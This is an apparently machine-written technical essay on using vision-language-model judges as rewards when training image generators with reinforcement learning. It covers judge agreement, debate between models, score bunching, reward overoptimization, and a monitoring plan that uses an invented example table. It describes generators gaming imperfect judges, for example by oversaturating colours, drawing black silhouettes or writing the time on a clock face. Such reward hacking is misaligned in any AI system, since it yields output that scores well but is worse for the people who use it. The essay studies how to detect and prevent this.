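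Hu and colleagues may have gained only about a percentage point from nine verdicts because their judges picked one of two images each time, which left few ties to break. Breaking ties is useful in RL only if the new differences reflect the images and not noise.

Averaging removes only random errors, so it may not help with the failure cases that Luo and colleagues describe. In one, the editor was told to make a man handsome and subtly smoothed his skin. The judge found no visible difference and gave 0 out of 25 for following the instruction. In another, the editor was told to remove a radiator and turn a cat brown. It removed the radiator but left the cat with harsh orange patches, and the judge gave it 22. A checklist would probably help with the cat, since the judge would have to check the colour separately.

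### Requiring two kinds of judge to agree

A second judge can catch the first judge's systematic errors if it doesn't make the same ones. *VLIC* (Sargent, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image compression, where a model rebuilds a picture from a small file. The model makes two reconstructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rates which is closer to the original on a scale from −5 to 5. Gemini sometimes favors a picture because of its position, so it rates each pair in both orders. The researchers do this three times, for a total of six calls per pair, and combine the results.

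The researchers then compare the VLM's choice with that of LPIPS, an older measure that uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two pictures look to people. If both rank the same reconstruction higher, the researchers use the pair for DPO training. Otherwise, they discard it.

Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of the pairs and both wrong on 4%. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree leaves 68% of the data, and 94% of those labels are correct. If the judges instead always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, and still only 80% of the labels are correct.

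In practice, the rule made little difference. Without LPIPS, one measure of how realistic the reconstructions looked was almost unchanged and another improved slightly. The main loss was in pixel-level accuracy. Adding the VLM to LPIPS did improve the results for human viewers, by 20 Elo points at the smaller of two file sizes and 9 points at the larger. This means people would prefer the new version about 53% and 51% of the time, respectively. Sargent and colleagues explain that the VLM's verdicts are noisier when the two pictures are more alike. An image judge could have the same problem when a generator improves and its pictures for a prompt differ less.

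LPIPS itself doesn't work for most generated images, because it needs an original to compare them with. A developer would have to pair the VLM with something that makes different mistakes, such as a program that reads text or a detector for malformed letters. Another VLM is a poor choice, as Bhatnagar's results on shared errors show. Discarding pairs on which the two judges disagree also works better for preventing harm than for teaching the generator something new. If the VLM always prefers the sign with the missing stroke and the letter detector always prefers the correct one, the developer discards every such pair, and the generator learns nothing from them about strokes. The developer would do better to use only the detector in that case.

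### Using the generator's own knowledge

The generator may contain information that its judge lacks. The film poster results in *Modal Aphasia* suggest that the part of a model that generates images may hold knowledge of shapes that never reaches the part that generates text. Developers can try to use that knowledge in two ways.

One method is to train a small scoring model on the generator's internal features, using human ratings. The features may record fine structure that an ordinary VLM misses, and the ratings show which structures are good. The scoring model should take its features from a frozen copy of the generator, because the generator's own features change as it trains. This method still needs ratings for every relevant kind of fault, and it can't detect faults that the features don't reflect.

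The other approach is to reward the generator for its own confidence, which needs no ratings. A developer can add noise to a finished picture, have the generator predict the noise, and give a higher reward when the prediction is accurate. Accurate predictions suggest that the picture fits what the generator has learned about images.

However, a model can be confident in its own errors. Suppose a generator draws a correct hand 30% of the time, a hand with two fused fingers 60% of the time, and something else 10% of the time. If confidence follows what the generator usually draws, the fused hand gets the highest reward and training makes it more common. If the generator drew correct hands 60% of the time, the same reward would help. Confidence is therefore most useful for making a generator more consistent at what it already tends to get right. For tasks it usually gets wrong, J could be negative.

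Before training, a developer can check whether the generator is more confident in correct images than in wrong ones for the same prompt. The developer has to repeat this check during training, because training changes both the generator's images and the confidence measure used to score them.

### Letting two models argue before the judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. For images, the debaters can be two VLMs that see the picture, while the judge is a language model that reads only their arguments. This could work if false claims are easier to expose than to defend, because the judge could then reach the right verdict without seeing the picture.

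In the café sign example, one E is missing a stroke. One VLM argues that the sign is correct, and the other argues that the first E has no middle bar. The judge can ask each of them to describe that letter in detail or mark it with a box. If the VLM that called the sign correct avoids the question or contradicts itself, the judge has a reason to believe the other one.

Debate works only if at least one debater notices the fault. If two VLMs each notice a missing stroke 10% of the time, independently, then at least one notices it 19% of the time. Even a perfect judge relying on what they saw couldn't do better than that. A debater could be told to argue that the sign is faulty whether or not it sees a fault, but then it may invent one. Liang and colleagues found that VLMs already do this sometimes when they have to choose a winner, and a judge that can't see the picture would struggle to notice.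 Letting the VLMs defend only what they believe avoids that problem, but then there is no debate when both miss the fault.

Good results on ordinary questions about photographs alone would not justify using debate as a reward, because those questions usually concern what is in a picture, and a judge of generated images must also notice subtle errors. A useful test would measure J for the verdicts after debate, separately for each skill, on images from the generator that the developer wants to train. Debate would have to beat both the better of the two VLMs working alone and a simple vote that uses the same number of calls. Beating only the blind judge would show just that the judge had learned something about the picture from the debaters.

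The test should also include debates in which the more persuasive VLM defends the wrong answer. If the judge tends to side with the more persuasive VLM, its errors will be systematic, and the generator can learn to produce the kinds of flaws that are easiest to defend.

Debate's extra model calls matter less if developers use debate only to label examples and then train an ordinary judge on the labels, as Zhao and colleagues did with their difference reports. The trained judge could grade images in a single call. But labels that are more accurate on a fixed set of images don't guarantee a better generator. To find out whether the generator improves, developers would still have to train one generator with a judge trained on the debate labels and another with a judge trained on the VLMs' direct verdicts, and then have people compare their images.

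## Recognising during training that the judge has reached its limit

A judge can pass every test before training and still become useless partway through, because training changes the images it has to grade. Its scores may bunch together, the reward may keep rising while people see no improvement, or the images may start to reflect the judge's biases.

### Scores that bunch together

*HPSv3++* (2026) reports that scores from the reward model HPSv3, trained mostly on images from older generators, bunched together during RL. Their standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.82. With a retrained version, also called HPSv3++, the standard deviation rose from 1.23 to 2.67.

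The spread of the judge's scores can shrink even when the judge is accurate, because images for the same prompt become more alike during RL. To check whether the judge has reached its limit, a developer can show people pairs of images that it scored almost equally. If people agree on which image is better, the judge is missing differences that they can see. If people can't choose either, a better judge won't help much, and the generator needs harder prompts or more varied samples.

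HPSv3++ retrained its judge in two stages. In the first, Qwen-Image, a stronger and newer generator, produced six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for matching the prompt and once for visual quality. Each training step computed one update from the new pairs and another from the old ones, so that the judge would not forget its earlier training. If the two conflicted, the part of the new update that worked against the old one was removed. Afterwards the spread of the judge's scores on Qwen-Image pictures had doubled, from 2.79 to 5.63, while on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 it had barely changed, from 3.53 to 3.65. HPSv3++ concludes that a narrow spread is a sign of unfamiliar images.

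The second stage added unlabelled images from several generators and from different points in RL runs. The judge also received two new inputs, an estimate of the generator's capability and a number for how far RL had progressed. Part of the training objective rewarded the judge for spreading out its scores, with a larger reward for stronger generators and later RL steps.

The wider spread is weak evidence that the new judge detects more, because the judge was trained towards a target of 1.4 times the first-stage spread by the end of an RL run. When the developers kept the images fixed and changed only the progress number, the spread rose to about 1.4 times the first-stage level for SDXL and Qwen-Image, even though the judge had no new information about the images. Under GRPO, a uniformly wider spread also has no effect on training.

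Agreement with people is better evidence. On pairs of Qwen-Image pictures, the second stage raised it from 74.7% to 79.1% for visual quality and from 79.8% to 88.1% for matching the prompt. But the developers had discarded a human label whenever HPSv3 and a 32-billion-parameter VLM both disagreed with it. This filter removes careless labels, but probably also some cases where people noticed a fault that both models missed. A new judge most needs to learn from those cases. The test pairs went through the same filter, so the accuracies may be too high.

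The developers also trained one copy of Qwen-Image with each judge and had 12 people compare the results on 100 prompts. People preferred the images from the new judge's generator 77.5% of the time. This large margin may partly reflect the newer VLM that the new judge builds on. The study also didn't include the untrained generator, so it can't show that the old judge had stopped helping. The developers add that the visual differences were less obvious under milder training settings.

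For three generators they also report GenEval scores during training, given here in percent.

| Generator | Judge | Start | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 86.9 | 85.6 | 84.3 | 83.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 87.0 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 82.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 87.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
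| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 96.8 |

By this measure, the new judge helps most on the two weaker generators, and on SDXL it only slows a decline. On Qwen-Image, the generator trained with the old judge was still improving at step 500 and had slightly overtaken the one trained with the new judge. If the strongest generator outgrows an old judge first, one would expect the opposite. However, only the Qwen-Image runs had a small KL penalty, which may explain part of the pattern. Other measures on Qwen-Image were better with the new judge, including automatic scores for aesthetics and human preference. But CLIPScore, which measures how similar an image is to its prompt, fell further with the new judge on both Qwen-Image and FLUX.

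If people can still tell the images apart, comparing them in pairs is an alternative to retraining. *Pref-GRPO* has a judge compare the images in a group two at a time and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. This training raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 61.3 to 69.5 on a benchmark that checks specific requirements, compared with 63.6 when a related judge scored images one at a time. The two judges were different models, so the gain may not all come from the pairwise comparisons.

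Win rates also make bunching hard to detect, because they spread out even when the judge cannot tell the images apart. With eight images, win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33 if the judge ranks the images consistently, and still about 0.19 if it picks each winner at random. A developer who uses win rates should repeat some comparisons and check that the same image wins each time.

### A rising reward without better images

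*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as an increase in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. The classic measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences, and the researchers trained other reward models on its labels. As they optimised language models against these imperfect copies, the copies' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

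For RL, the gain in the gold score follows

d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the judge's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. The top of the curve is fairly flat. Going 20% past the peak costs only 2% of the best gain, but going twice as far costs 39%. Checks can therefore be some distance apart, as long as the developer doesn't ignore them.

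Larger language models gained less from this optimisation, but they peaked at about the same distance as smaller ones. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who switches to a larger generator but keeps the same judge. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it offered no clear advantage over stopping early in that setup, unlike in the Flow-GRPO image experiments.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data used to train the judge as a variable. Their law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in performance for judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The problem still occurs when the preference pairs are collected in advance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in language models trained directly on fixed pairs, with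 GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The values of α and β in these papers shouldn't be used for an image generator, but the shape of the curve is a good reason to expect a peak.

The FLUX.1-dev run with HPSv3 seems to follow such a curve. Its aesthetic score rose at every check, from 6.00 to 6.51, while GenEval peaked at step 200 and ended below its starting value.

A second judge may fail to reveal the problem if it resembles the first. When *Pref-GRPO* trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, three other preference and aesthetic scores also rose, but scores on two prompt-matching benchmarks fell, from 61.3 to 58.8 on one that checks specific requirements and from 48.2 to 46.8 on T2I-CompBench. When UnifiedReward was the judge, both benchmarks and every quality score rose, even though the images were becoming visibly and unnaturally dark. Neither the quality scores nor the benchmarks revealed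 the darkening, so some people have to look at the images.

Some signs that the judge has reached its limit are visible in the generated images. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that training against a judge of aesthetics tends to produce oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while training against a judge of prompt-matching tends to produce deformed objects. Noise left over from sampling can also earn a reward because the judge mistakes it for fine texture.

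Sometimes the judge can recognise the fault, but the reward is based on a question that doesn't cover it. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) asked a VLM whether an analogue clock showed 4:45, and used its answer to steer a generator during generation. This produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face. A longer, stricter question helped when there were few loopholes, but became unreliable with four or more conditions. Three short questions, one each about the hour, minute and second hands, worked better. The method searched for one good image and didn't train the generator, but a generator trained on the original question could also learn to write the time on the face.

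Zhao and colleagues met two cases in training. One was the editor that returned its input almost untouched, where raising the weight on carrying out the instruction from 0.5 to 0.6 helped only slightly. The other was an image generator rewarded only for following the prompt, which answered short prompts that just named an object with a bare black silhouette. As with the editor, they changed the reward to a product:

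prompt-following × (0.4 + 0.6 × quality)

A silhouette that scores 1 for following the prompt and 0 for quality now earns 0.4, while a proper picture that scores 0.9 and 0.8 on the same measures earns 0.79.

In cases like these, replacing the judge would be a waste. The developer can ask the judge directly about the fault, for example whether the object is only a black shape. If it answers correctly for images with and without the fault, the question used in training or the formula needs changing. If it can't tell them apart, the judge needs retraining.

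### The judge's habits in the pictures

A generator can also learn a judge's aesthetic preferences. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) studies generators that learn from a VLM critic's written corrections. When an image misses a requirement, the critic writes a fuller prompt, and training makes the generator respond to the original prompt as it would to the fuller one. In one example, the prompt asked for four brown monkeys and the generator drew three. The critic's prompt restored the number but also placed the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light.

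The critic added unrequested scenery or lighting in 59% to 74% of its rewrites. To measure how the critic's habits spread to the generator, Li and colleagues told it to include a sunset in every rewrite. The share of the generator's images with sunsets rose from 2.2% to over 80% within five rounds. When the generator's improved copy became the teacher each round, the share reached 98% after two rounds. The score for matching the prompt doesn't penalise unrequested lighting, so a developer who watched only that score could miss the change.

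The sunset habit was introduced deliberately, but natural habits also spread. In one run, warm light appeared in only 4.5% of the ordinary critic's rewrites, yet 25.9% of the images had sunset light. Random mistakes did far less damage. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the valid critiques with critiques meant for other prompts, their method's score fell only from 30.9 to 28.4, still well above the untrained generator's 19.6.

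Even when stricter rewriting rules told the critic to change less, 75.5% of images still had a sunset. Li and colleagues' solution, Hindsight Twins, has the critic write its fuller prompt with a blank where the error was. They fill the blank once with the correct detail ("four") and once with what the image showed ("three"), and train only on the difference between the generator's responses to the two versions. The log and the sunset are in both versions, so they mostly cancel out. Sunsets stayed at 2.4%, and the generator still learned the corrections.

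A judge that returns only a number can pass on a preference, such as one for mossy logs, only by giving higher scores to images that match it. Optimising against UnifiedReward has produced dark images, and optimising against HPSv2 has produced oversaturated ones, which suggests that this happens. To catch it, a developer can keep a set of prompts that don't mention lighting, background or style, generate images from them at intervals during training, and count how many have a sunset, a dark palette or a plain background. A VLM can do the counting, since these features are easy to recognise. If one becomes more common, the developer can generate the same scene with and without it and check whether the judge scores the version with it higher.

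### How long a trained judge stays valid

The most careful evidence on how a judge's accuracy changes as the models it judges improve comes from text. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges on mathematics answers from older language models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. All nine did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

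Some of that drop could arise because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to detect. But judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them than judges trained on the older ones, so unfamiliarity also contributes to the drop. The retrained judges remained usable on older answers, where their accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

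A developer may not have to train a new judge from scratch. Singh and colleagues trained three of the old judges further on newer answers, and two came within a point of judges trained only on those answers. The third remained 3.3 points behind.

New questions often reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions absent from their training than on new answers to familiar questions. A developer who retrains an image judge should therefore probably include the prompts the generator is training on, as well as its latest images.

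These comparisons are between separate models, but a generator can also move beyond what its judge can reliably score within a single training run. *CoRe* (2026) trained a small video generator against a fixed judge that scores the generator's compressed internal representation of a video. Within a few hundred updates, the generator's output had moved outside the range of examples the judge was trained on, and its videos collapsed. *CoRe* therefore refits the judge on the generator's current output throughout training. The refitting has to keep the judge measuring quality, rather than merely teach it to tell generated videos from real ones.

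### Monitoring a run

Before training starts, the developer needs a second judge that never contributes to the reward. It should be a different kind of model or program, such as a detector or a text reader, because VLMs tend to miss the same faults. The developer also needs a fixed set of prompts outside the training set and a schedule for human checks. At each check, people label new images for those prompts, mixed with some from the start of training so that their standards don't drift. The developer then recomputes the judge's pass rates on the new images, separately for each skill. A run with larger updates needs more frequent checks because it moves away from the starting model faster.

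Suppose a developer trains a generator to draw shop signs, and the reward comes from a VLM that passes or fails the lettering. The second judge is a detector for malformed letters. Every 100 steps, the generator draws eight signs for each of 50 prompts, and people label all 400 images. The developer also counts neon signs, which none of the prompts mention. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Judge passes | Detector passes | People pass | True pass rate | False pass rate | J | Neon signs |
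|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% | 40% | 95% | 20% | 0.75 | 6% |
| 100 | 69% | 61% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 0.65 | 9% |
| 200 | 85% | 71% | 72% | 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 18% |
| 300 | 94% | 70% | 73% | 96% | 90% | 0.06 | 37% |
| 400 | 96% | 62% | 66% | 96% | 96% | 0.00 | 55% |

At step 200 the generator is still improving, but the false pass rate has doubled since the last check. The remaining errors are increasingly ones the judge misses. This is the time to start collecting labels for a new judge, before progress stops.

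At step 300 the reward has risen by another nine points. People see a gain of one point, well within the margin of error of about six, and the detector registers none. J is close to zero. The developer should pause training here. The last row shows that if training continued, the reward would keep rising while the signs got worse.

The developer next examines the wrong signs that the judge passed, 97 of them at step 300. Suppose 82 of these have a letter with a missing or merged stroke. The developer asks the judge directly about the strokes on these 82 signs and on 82 correct ones. The judge reports a fault in 9 of the faulty signs and 7 of the correct ones, so it can't tell them apart, and a better question won't help. The developer has to retrain the judge to check strokes or use a different judge for them. If the judge had caught 70 of the 82 and seldom raised a false alarm, the developer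 would only have needed to add the question to the reward.

The developer retrains the judge on labelled signs from steps 200 and 300, holding out the signs for some prompts as a test. If J on the held-out signs is, say, 0.6, training can resume. It should resume from step 200, because people found the generator about equally accurate at both steps and it draws twice as many neon signs at step 300. The developer should also check whether the new judge favours neon by showing it the same word with and without neon.

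If the developer puts the letter detector into the reward instead, it can no longer serve as the independent check, and the developer needs another one. If no available judge reaches a useful J on the remaining errors, the developer should stop and keep the generator from step 200. The developer should also stop if people find almost no mistakes in the signs, unless harder prompts produce new ones.

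The four human checks up to step 300 cover 1,600 images. If three people label each image and each label takes ten seconds, the labelling takes about 13 hours of work in total.
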